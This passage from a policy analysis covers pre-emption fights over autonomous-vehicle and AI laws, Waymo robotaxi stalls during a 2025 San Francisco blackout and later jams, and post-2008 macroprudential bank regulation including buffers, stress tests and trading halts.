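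Unions have often had more success in the states. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, campaigned for a California law requiring a trained person in every large self-driving truck. The legislature passed such bills in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed both. The federal truck bill would give unions part of what they want, including on-board operators for some loads and seats on the committee. It would also extend existing federal pre-emption to self-driving trucks, which could block a stricter state law.

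Safety groups object that the truck bill would weaken safety standards and let untested vehicles spread rapidly, according to *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026). The requirement for a safety case partly addresses this objection, but critics can reasonably reply that a company's own argument for safety is not an independent test.

States and cities mainly want to keep control of what happens on their roads. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but it never became law. City transport officials feared that its pre-emption of rules on "performance" could extend to how a car behaves in traffic. The 2017 bill preserved state traffic and congestion rules unless they were an "unreasonable restriction" on a vehicle's design or performance. The 2026 bill drops this condition, a real concession to the states. Cities may still gain little,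 because some states also restrict them. A 2017 Texas law, for example, bars cities from regulating automated vehicles.

The truck provisions have better prospects than the SELF DRIVE Act, the bill on cars. A House subcommittee approved that bill by only 12 votes to 11 in February, and the parties on the full committee had still not agreed on it by June, according to Peters and colleagues. The committee's leaders hoped to add it to the larger transport bill, but that bill had not become law by mid-November either. Any bill Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

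Democrats won control of the House in November, and some campaigners want them to start again on transport. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the transport committee, has refused because, as Wilson quotes him, "we just don't have the time". So the truck rules are likely to return in some form.

### One law for both halves in Britain

Britain regulates the car, the driver and the service under one law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Once a vehicle is authorised, a company called the *authorised self-driving entity* is responsible for how it drives.

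If such a car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat has not committed an offence, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The authorities can fine the company, order it to fix the software, or suspend the authorisation. They therefore do not have to decide whether they are dealing with a faulty product or a bad driver.

The Act also gives local authorities a role. A company that wants to run a robotaxi service can apply for a special permit. Before granting one, the government must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services likely to be affected, so they can raise the problem of blocked streets before the cars arrive. If the service resembles a taxi, the government also needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

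This was easier to arrange in Britain than it would be in the United States, because Parliament can legislate for both vehicles and roads. The Act is mostly untried. The government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027, after writing the detailed rules. The Act brings the authorities together but gives none of them the job of coordinating robotaxis from competing companies.

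### Attempts to displace state AI laws

AI has no equivalent of the 1966 Act. Congress has not set general safety standards for AI models, and the states have acted first. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (June 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them not to.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The White House then failed to get the ban into a defence bill. Congresswoman Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, describes both attempts as near-disasters because a ban would have wiped out the state laws on advanced models.

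Since then, the administration has tried to act without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 created a group of government lawyers whose only task is to challenge state AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a further theory, that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" if it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

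Honda won *Geier* with a similar argument, but it could point to a detailed federal standard for the equipment at issue. Federal law has no comparable standard for AI models. The privacy group EPIC argues that the Commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. The courts may not settle the question soon, because Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one before any judge had ruled on the original.

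### Developing a model and using it

On 4 June 2026 Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have pre-empted any state or local law that specifically targets the development of AI models. States could still have regulated the use and deployment of AI, and the draft would have preserved laws that apply to everyone and the right to sue. The pre-emption would have ended after three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

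Under this draft, the federal government would have regulated the model itself, like a car, and states would have regulated its use, like traffic. A state could not have required a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities during training, but it could still have penalised an employer for using the finished model to discriminate against job applicants.

However, the AI draft went further than the 1966 Act, which displaces a state vehicle standard only where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance. The draft would have displaced every state law aimed at AI development, including laws on subjects Congress had not regulated. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The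 closest substitute in the office's summary is a pilot programme to design a template for documenting models.

The main argument for national rules is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so if state rules differ, it has to meet the strictest rule everywhere or withdraw from some states. Scott Peters, a Democrat who supported the draft and its successor, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The argument is weaker for rules on use, because a company can change how an agent operates in Ohio more easily than it can retrain the model for Ohio.

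Critics doubted that the federal rules would be worth the loss of state ones. Brad Carson, president of the policy group ARI, told Roll Call that pre-emption would be a "generational mistake" because states had protected the public while Congress was stuck. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but thought its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written. The three-year limit partly addressed this concern, since states would have recovered their powers if the federal rules had proved weak. But three years is a long time in AI, and no state could have tried a different rule for developers during that period.

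### A narrower bill and a new Congress

The draft also split Democrats between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan followed with a new bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas, all related to catastrophic risk: transparency, independent audits and incident reports. The summary no longer mentions a three-year limit. The new clause is closer to the 1966 model, because it removes state powers only in areas where the bill creates federal rules. It targets the California, New York and Illinois laws on the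 most advanced models.

After the November elections gave Democrats control of both houses, Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. The comparison would not always be simple. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report any incident or near miss, and a state gave them three days but covered only incidents that caused harm, the state's deadline would be stricter but the federal law would cover more events.

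Developers could also lose their main benefit from a federal law, because a federal floor would still allow 50 different sets of stricter state rules. In early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empted state AI laws, and Trahan was still rewriting the bill. The new version would also require developers to report near misses and let the government order them to correct a problem or pause a model.

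### Who would govern interaction?

AI agents interact while people are using them, so a line between development and use would seem to leave interaction to the states. Suppose two retail chains in Ohio use pricing agents, and the agents learn to avoid price wars. Under the June draft, Ohio could have restricted how the chains use the agents, for example by limiting how often they may change prices, but it could not have required developers to train the underlying models differently.

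This would rule out some useful state measures. When the model itself contributes to a collective problem, as with the buying agents that tended to accept the first offer, the simplest remedy may be a requirement for developers. The FRONTIER Act would leave states more room to impose such requirements, because a rule against training agents to keep prices high is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The division is also hard to apply when one company is both developer and deployer. A robotaxi company may develop the driving software and also operate the taxis, and an AI company may train a model and run agents on it for its customers. If a state required everyone who runs agents to report harmful encounters between them, the AI company could argue that the FRONTIER Act protected it, as a developer, from new reporting duties. The bill preserves state rules for deployers and users, but courts would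 have to decide where a developer's role ends.

The federal government would have a better view of the whole country, but the FRONTIER Act's duties apply to each developer and its own models. The government could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But if thousands of businesses ran their agents on that model, suspending it would stop all those agents at once and could itself cause widespread disruption. Before suspending it, an official would need to know who depended on the model, and the summary of the bill mentions no duty to collect that information.

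States are also less suited to managing AI traffic than road traffic. A highway department controls the road and can close a lane. An online marketplace can have buyers in all 50 states and sellers abroad, so a state can regulate the businesses within its borders but sees only part of what their agents do. The companies that run marketplaces and payment networks are better placed to see and slow the traffic, but neither bill's rules for advanced AI would require them to do so.

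## What did robotaxi fleets reveal that tests of single cars did not?

Waymo's driverless robotaxis crash much less often than cars driven by people. But a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many of them stopped at junctions at the same time, where they held up an ambulance and two fire crews. Nothing in their crash record had indicated that this would happen.

### How often robotaxis crash

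Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a serious injury or a death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
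| With any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| With an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Over the whole distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death. Waymo had three.

Waymo made this comparison itself, though it relies on crash reports that federal rules require and publishes the data for others to check. The human figures come from police records, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate. The human figures include drunk and tired drivers. The comparison also excludes motorways and does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

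An independent study also found fewer crashes, but a smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It includes only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' overall, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. These results are based on only 64 Waymo crashes.

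Insurance claims provide a third measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the average driver, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving new cars with modern safety aids.

None of these figures include a robotaxi that blocks a street for an hour without touching anything. Waymo's comparison even leaves out a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped robotaxi and hits a third car. This omission is reasonable because police records do not count untouched vehicles either, but the crash rate therefore captures little of the trouble a stationary car can cause.

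### What vehicle standards have achieved

Product regulation has a much longer record with ordinary cars. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits federal standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. The agency estimates that the standards cost roughly $1 trillion and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. It was assessing its own rules, but even if it had overestimated the benefits tenfold, they would still exceed the costs.

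Some of the credit belongs to rules for drivers. *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) reports an earlier NHTSA estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012, including 329,715 saved by seat belts. A federal standard can put a belt in every car, but belts only help people who wear them, and state laws and police enforcement encouraged people to buckle up.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

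On a Saturday just before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, police directed traffic, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. If a car's software is uncertain, it requests confirmation that it may cross from a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car over a wireless link. The car waits for the answer, which usually comes soon. Waymo (2026) described what happened that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that issue robotaxi permits.

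| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | Some traffic lights are out, but the cars cross without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and hurries to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except in areas still without power |

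Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but also stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, sometimes in the middle of junctions. In over 96 per cent of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some stops had ordinary causes, such as a queue of traffic.

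The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled. Only 829 were in the area, so this figure probably counts stops rather than cars. The authority also counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which matches the remaining 4 per cent in Waymo's filing.

The most serious consequences were for the emergency services. At least three robotaxis got in their way, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructing firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In its filing, Waymo mentions none of these delays. It reports only that emergency workers had to move two of its cars, and declines to speculate about the workers' experience.

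### A queue for remote help

Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car. But during the blackout, hundreds of cars with the same software met the same problem within a few hours. This was a case of common exposure, and the cars also all relied on the same team of assistants.

Such a service can become overloaded suddenly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 829 cars share 20 assistants and each answer takes half a minute, so the team can give 40 answers a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a question every two hours, so the team receives about seven a minute and most of the assistants are idle.

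Now suppose that in a blackout each car drives for only ten minutes after an answer before it has to ask again. The team can no longer keep up, and the time from a car's question to its answer becomes

*W* = *N* / *X* − *Z*

Here *N* is the number of cars, *X* is the number of answers the team can give per minute, *Z* is the number of minutes a car drives between an answer and its next question, and *W* is the number of minutes it waits for an answer. Each car asks once every *Z* + *W* minutes, so the fleet asks *N*/(*Z* + *W*) questions a minute. An overloaded team answers *X* a minute, and the wait grows until the two rates are equal. With these numbers, *W* is 829/40 − 10, or about 10.7 minutes. At any moment about 430 cars, more than half the fleet, would be standing still.

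An examiner who sent a single car to a dark junction would have seen it wait half a minute and then cross safely. Even a blackout that affected 200 of the cars would have caused no backlog. This fits Waymo's explanation that it had introduced the confirmation checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages, but that it had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

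Real delays can be longer than the formula predicts, because a waiting car may block others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. Smith also suspects that companies in this industry are bad at sorting requests when there are too many, which could make delays keep growing.

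Waymo's main fixes are meant to make cars ask for help less often. Its staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so they ask fewer questions. An alarm also warns the company when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase. In the example above, if each car drove for 25 minutes between questions instead of ten, the 20 assistants could keep up.

### One company's fault or a problem of the system?

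There are good reasons to call this a product fault. One company wrote the software and organised the remote help, and it could change both on its own. The remedy Smith proposes would also apply to each car. Waymo's cars count as "level 4" on the industry's scale, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. Such a car should be able to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a reasonably safe state in which to stop, and Smith wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. If a car simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, it might belong in level 3, which requires a person to be ready to take over.

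An examiner could check this by putting one car at a junction without power and cutting its link to the remote assistants. The test would be realistic because a power cut can also disable mobile networks.

But Smith also criticises companies for treating each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. A car that pulled over to the kerb would pass the examiner's test, but 400 cars looking for space in the same few streets might not find enough. The jams also depended on things outside the robotaxis, including the power supply, the traffic lights and thousands of human drivers. Waymo says the outage and the dead lights were the main causes of the gridlock, and that its cars only added to it.

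Because the cars all belonged to one company, the blackout is stronger evidence for developer-level rules than for system-level ones. A regulator could have required Waymo to show in advance that it could cope if most of its fleet needed help at once. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, says in a news story on LexisNexis that after such a poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rule-making needed to address.

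A developer-level rule would be less effective if several companies had large fleets in the same streets. Each company might show that it could clear its own cars quickly, assuming its recovery trucks could get through. But if all the fleets stalled together, one company's cars could block another's trucks. Only an exercise involving every fleet would reveal this.

### The jams of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck again after the Independence Day fireworks, this time because of heavy traffic. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that the traffic stranded dozens of them in the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. Nobody was hurt, although one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026).

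The software update for dark traffic lights could not help a robotaxi with an empty battery. A reserve that is enough for one car on an ordinary evening may be too small when a crowd leaves at once. A car that runs out delays those behind it, including other robotaxis with low batteries, which can then run out too.

Waymo's contribution to the jams is uncertain. Uber, a competitor, sent a letter blaming Waymo's cars for several obstructions. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, also mentions that more visitors came than expected and that many brought their own cars. Those cars might have filled the roads even without robotaxis.

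Within three weeks of the blackout, a judge at the Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how many cars had stopped, for how long and why. In March 2026, a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held a hearing at which Waymo apologised. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie contacted the state after the July jams about what could be done.

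### What cities can ask of a fleet

The most direct tool is an *emergency geofence*, a boundary on a digital map used to direct a company to keep its cars away from, for example, a burning building. SFCTA says the city expects Waymo to comply with geofences and with the communication rules in AB 1777, a California law on how autonomous vehicles deal with emergency crews.

A geofence works better for a single fire than for a blackout across a third of the city. During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to park and brought them back in waves. Ordering them all out of the area at once would have made them cross more dark junctions. With several fleets, a geofence could also send everyone's cars down the same detour, much like the drivers in Braess's network, so the city might need to assign companies different routes.

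Robotaxi companies and city officials need to be able to reach each other. At the hearing, officials complained that Waymo had once taken almost an hour to respond. Waymo has since given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency. The company and the city also agree that fire crews and police have to remove disabled robotaxis too often.

Cities also want better data. California already requires companies to report stops of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures. It made the same claim for its blackout figures before publishing them voluntarily. At the hearing it still declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it runs for each remote operator. IIHS found that companies must report crashes to the federal government but not mileage, so nobody can calculate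 comparable crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

Requiring a minimum number of remote assistants per car would be simple to enforce but could be wasteful. In the earlier example, Waymo would need about 40 assistants to keep up with requests during the blackout, but only four on a normal day. A regulator could instead require the company to answer most requests within a minute during a simulated citywide power cut. The company could then choose between hiring more people and writing software that needs less help.

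The same exercise could determine how fast a fleet may grow. The Commission has asked whether companies should have to submit a new attestation when they make certain changes to where and how their cars operate. Waymo objects that this makes sense for newcomers but not for companies with experience on the road. The blackout weakens that argument, because the confirmation checks had worked well until the fleet became much larger. But the Commission's proposal would not require a new attestation when a company only adds cars.

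SFCTA is using a federal grant to plan joint emergency procedures with a neighbouring county. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley had called for such planning before the blackout, and specifically mentioned overwhelmed remote assistants and cars blocking the road. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee, which the government has since disbanded, also recommended emergency plans for transport systems.

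### Designing for mistakes

Road engineers have long planned for failures they cannot entirely prevent. In their *Safe System* approach, they assume that people will make mistakes and try to keep those mistakes from killing anyone. A roundabout, for example, makes drivers slow down and turns most potential side-on collisions into glancing ones. Lower speeds help because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car has 56 per cent less kinetic energy at 20 mph than at 30 mph.

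For robotaxis, this approach would assume that some cars will stop unexpectedly, however good the software becomes. A city could prepare without knowing in advance why a car might stop, for example by keeping robotaxis from waiting on the main routes to hospitals, or by stationing tow trucks near a large event before it starts.

The approach has a promising record. Sweden has cut its road deaths by more than half since adopting it in 1997, but cars also became safer over that period, so the effect of the approach itself is hard to isolate. In the United States, NHTSA calls the approach the cornerstone of national road safety strategy and treats safer vehicles as one part of it.

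Jensen describes a study by the epidemiologist Leon Robertson, who estimated that federal and state measures, from vehicle standards to drunk-driving enforcement, together prevented 5.8 million deaths between 1968 and 2015. This is almost ten times NHTSA's earlier estimate for vehicle technology. The difference does not show how many lives better roads or policing saved, because the two studies cover different measures and both depend on estimates of how many people would have died without those measures.

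To judge whether geofences or staffing rules work, cities would need to measure effects that crash statistics leave out, such as the total number of minutes that stalled robotaxis delay ambulances each year.

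## What did financial regulators learn from supervising banks one at a time?

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, supervisors mostly tried to keep each bank solvent and expected a stable financial system to follow. During the crisis, banks protected themselves by selling assets and lending less, and their combined actions made the crisis worse. Regulators have since added tools for the system as a whole. There is evidence that some of these tools work, but some lending moves to firms that the tools don't cover, and critics say most of the tools still treat banks one at a time.

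### Why sound banks were not enough

*Microprudential* supervision tries to keep each financial firm from failing, mainly to protect its depositors and investors. *Macroprudential* supervision tries to prevent distress across the financial system that would damage the wider economy. *The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) quotes a comparison of the first to medicine, which saves individual lives, and the second to public health, which protects whole populations.

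Crockett, then head of the BIS, a bank for central banks, drew this distinction well before the crisis in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (2000). He argued that keeping every bank sound is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable financial system. The occasional failure of a bank does little harm, and protecting every bank gives all of them less reason to be careful. What banks do to stay sound can also harm the system. For example, it is prudent for one bank to lend less in a recession, but if all banks do so, more of their customers go bankrupt and the quality of their existing loans falls.

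Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, concluded that the soundness of each firm is neither necessary nor sufficient for the soundness of the system. Microprudential supervisors treat risk as something that happens to a bank, while macroprudential supervisors assume that banks create part of the risk through their own reactions. Borio would also reverse the microprudential order of setting requirements. Supervisors would first decide how large a loss the whole system could bear, then set each bank's requirement according to how much it adds to that loss. This is the financial equivalent of deriving the rules for each product from a limit on the whole system.

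Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues (2009) argued in *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* that highly regulated banks in well-regulated countries had been central to the crisis, so extending the same rules to other firms would not have prevented it, contrary to the popular view. They also doubted that new financial products were to blame, since by their reckoning this was closer to the hundredth banking crisis than the first.

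### A bank that has to sell

Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 95 of debt and 5 of *equity*, the owners' money. Its assets are twenty times its equity, the most its supervisor allows. The assets then lose 1 per cent of their value. The owners bear the loss, which leaves assets of 99 and equity of 4, a ratio of almost 25. To return to 20, the bank has to reduce its assets to 80, so it sells 19 and uses the money to repay debt.

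If only one bank sells assets worth 19, their price hardly moves, but if all banks hold the same assets and each sells 19, the price falls by a further 1 per cent.

| | Assets | Equity | Assets divided by equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| After the first loss of 1% | 99 | 4 | 24.75 |
| After selling 19 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| After prices fall by another 1% | 79.2 | 3.2 | 24.75 |
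| After selling 15.2 | 64 | 3.2 | 20 |

If prices keep falling in proportion to the amount sold, the sales get smaller each time and eventually stop. By then each bank has assets of about 43 and equity of about 2.2. It has lost 2.8, although the original shock cost it only 1. The calculation assumes the banks sell just before each price fall. In reality they would also lose money on what they sold. After every round, a supervisor who examined any one bank would find it back within its limit.

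The bank could also have met the limit by raising 0.95 of new equity without selling any assets, since 99 is twenty times 4.95. This would have been far better for the other banks, but investors are reluctant to put money into a bank during a crisis, and existing owners do not want to share future profits. American supervisors took this into account in 2009, when they told ten of the largest banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. They set a dollar amount instead of a ratio, so the banks could not comply by shrinking.

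The year before, banks had sold assets at low prices and cut lending. According to research cited by Kress and Zhang, new loans to large borrowers fell by 79 per cent between mid-2007 and late 2008.

### What the new tools act on

After the crisis, regulators created or strengthened several tools that address different parts of this problem.

| Tool | What it does | Main problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
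| Countercyclical buffer | Makes banks build up equity in good times and lets them use it in bad times | Forced selling and cuts in lending |
| Surcharge for the largest banks | Requires more equity from banks whose failure would do the most damage | Contagion |
| System-wide stress test | Shows how many firms would react to the same shock | Amplification and common exposure |
| Resolution plan | Prepares a way to wind down a failing bank | Contagion |
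| Trading halt | Stops trading when prices move too fast | Amplification |

The *countercyclical buffer* exists because ordinary measures of risk are misleading over time. Crockett observed that they tend to be lowest near the peak of a boom, when prices are high and few borrowers default, but the danger is greatest. A buffer also has to be usable. Suppose the bank in the example starts with equity of 6 and has to hold 6 per cent of its assets as equity, including a buffer of 1 per cent. After a loss of 1, it has equity of 5 and assets of 99, so its equity is 5.05 per cent of its assets. If the requirement stays at 6 per cent, the bank still has to sell almost 16 of its assets. If the regulator releases the buffer, the requirement falls to 5 per cent and the bank does not have to sell anything.

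Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted a formula to raise the requirement whenever lending grew unusually fast, because officials come under pressure not to end a boom. Most countries instead left the decision to officials. In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut the buffer to zero when the pandemic began in March 2020 and later rebuilt it. The committee has kept it at 2 per cent while warning that linked shocks have become more likely, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). The United States had never raised its buffer above zero when Kress and Zhang wrote in 2024.

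The surcharge is the tool closest to Borio's idea. International regulators score the largest banks on their size, links to other firms, complexity, business abroad and how hard they would be to replace. A higher score means a higher equity requirement, so two banks with equally safe loans can face different requirements. A bank can reduce its surcharge by becoming smaller or simpler.

*Stress tests* vary in how much of the system they cover. The main American test examines each large bank separately. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, voted 6–1 to seek public comment on the test's scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Federal Reserve Board (2026) says this will make the test more transparent and banks' requirements less volatile. However, banks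 may all move into the assets that the published models treat as safe, which would increase their exposure to the same assets.

In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England tested about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds together. It asked how each would react to a sudden market shock, worked out the combined effect, and asked again. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that said they would not lend. Testing any one firm alone would have missed this, because each firm's plan was reasonable if the others acted as that firm expected.

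A *resolution plan* sets out how the authorities could close a large bank without a panic or a rescue at public expense. These plans have a mixed record. When Credit Suisse was about to fail in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for it but arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead. Such a sale may be impossible in future. *Big banks could be sidelined from future rescue deals* (Clancy, 2025) reports a concern at the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, that the largest banks may already be too big to take on another bank's assets.

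### The flash crash and trading halts

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, describes how a fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

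High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then sold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended with only about 200 more than they started with. The selling program was set to sell 9% of trading volume, so it responded to all this trading as if demand were strong. If volume rises from 20,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a program with this rule sells 9,000 a minute instead of 1,800, even if no additional investor wants to keep any.

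The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds under an automatic rule, and the price started to recover. Trading in individual shares was chaotic for longer. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Better rules for products could have helped, since the selling program had no price limit. But the high-speed programs were working as their owners intended, and the selling program would have passed a test in a calm market. The pause worked without anyone having to know who was at fault, and the exact cause is still disputed. Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, who pleaded guilty to manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel.

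US exchanges now apply price bands to individual shares. For the largest companies, nobody can normally trade more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A separate rule halts trading across the whole market when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020.

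Trading halts can also do harm. In August 2015 US exchanges stopped trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times in one day, which made it hard for traders to value funds that held the halted shares. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading across the whole market when prices fell by 5 per cent and stopped it for the rest of the day at 7 per cent. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market closed. Both halts took effect on two of the first four days, and the authorities withdrew the rule.

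### Do the tools work?

The best evidence on buffers comes from Spain, which in 2000 began making banks set aside extra money in good years. The rules affected some banks more than others, so Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) could compare the firms that borrowed from them. In the crisis, an additional buffer of 1 percentage point increased a bank's lending to firms by 9 percentage points. The firms' employment was 6 points higher and their chance of survival 1 point higher. Spain still needed European loans to rescue its banks in 2012, because the buffers were far too small for the losses that followed its property boom.

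Results from other countries are similar but less striking. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo et al., 2020) combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, tighter rules reduced credit growth, but their effect on house prices was weaker and less certain. Slower credit growth is only an indirect sign of safety, and large crises are too rare for anyone to measure directly how many the rules have prevented.

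When a regulator raises banks' equity requirements, other lenders can replace some of the lost credit. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) examines Britain before the 2008 financial crisis, when the regulator set a different equity requirement for each bank. These requirements didn't apply to branches of foreign banks, which were supervised by regulators in their home countries. When British requirements rose, the banks they covered lent less, but the foreign branches lent more and replaced about a third of the lost credit.

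Tighter rules for banks can also push lending outside the banking system. Non-bank lenders' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and Buchak and colleagues (2018) attribute about 60 per cent of this growth to tighter bank regulation. This shift is not always bad for stability, because lenders without depositors cannot suffer a depositor run. But these lenders often borrow from banks, so the risk can return to banks in a form that is harder to detect.

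### Are these really rules for the system?

Kress and Zhang, both former Federal Reserve lawyers, call it a myth that "we are all macroprudentialists now", as an American central banker declared in 2015. They argue that most of the new tools are "supersized" versions of the old ones.

Capital rules strongly support the argument that regulators still supervise banks one at a time. The reforms raised the basic equity requirement from an effective 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets to 7 per cent, but supervisors still calculate the ratio for each bank separately. The American stress test has the same limitation, because it leaves out how one bank's reaction would affect the others. Rules that make each bank hold plenty of cash and easily sold assets can even backfire, because in a panic a bank may protect its own supply by refusing to lend to others that need it.

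Kress and Zhang place the surcharge and the countercyclical buffer close to the macroprudential end, and count two other reforms as fully macroprudential. One limits a large bank's exposure to any single counterparty, which directly restricts contagion. The other requires many trades to go through a *clearing house*, a firm that stands between buyer and seller and pays if either defaults. A clearing house can stop one failure from spreading, but everyone comes to depend on it.

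The collapse of Archegos in 2021 supports the argument for supervising banks as a system as well as one at a time. Archegos, a private investment firm, had borrowed from several banks to bet heavily on the same few shares. Each bank could examine its own loan but could not see the others. When the shares fell, the banks rushed to sell what they held as security and together lost more than $10 billion. Two years later, Silicon Valley Bank failed after depositors with similar businesses, whose deposits were mostly above the insurance limit, withdrew their money at once.

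Defenders of the reforms can cite Crockett's definition, which classifies a rule more by its purpose than its form. Crockett pointed out that supervisory tools necessarily operate on individual firms. By this definition, a surcharge based on the damage a bank's failure would cause is macroprudential even though it applies to each bank separately.

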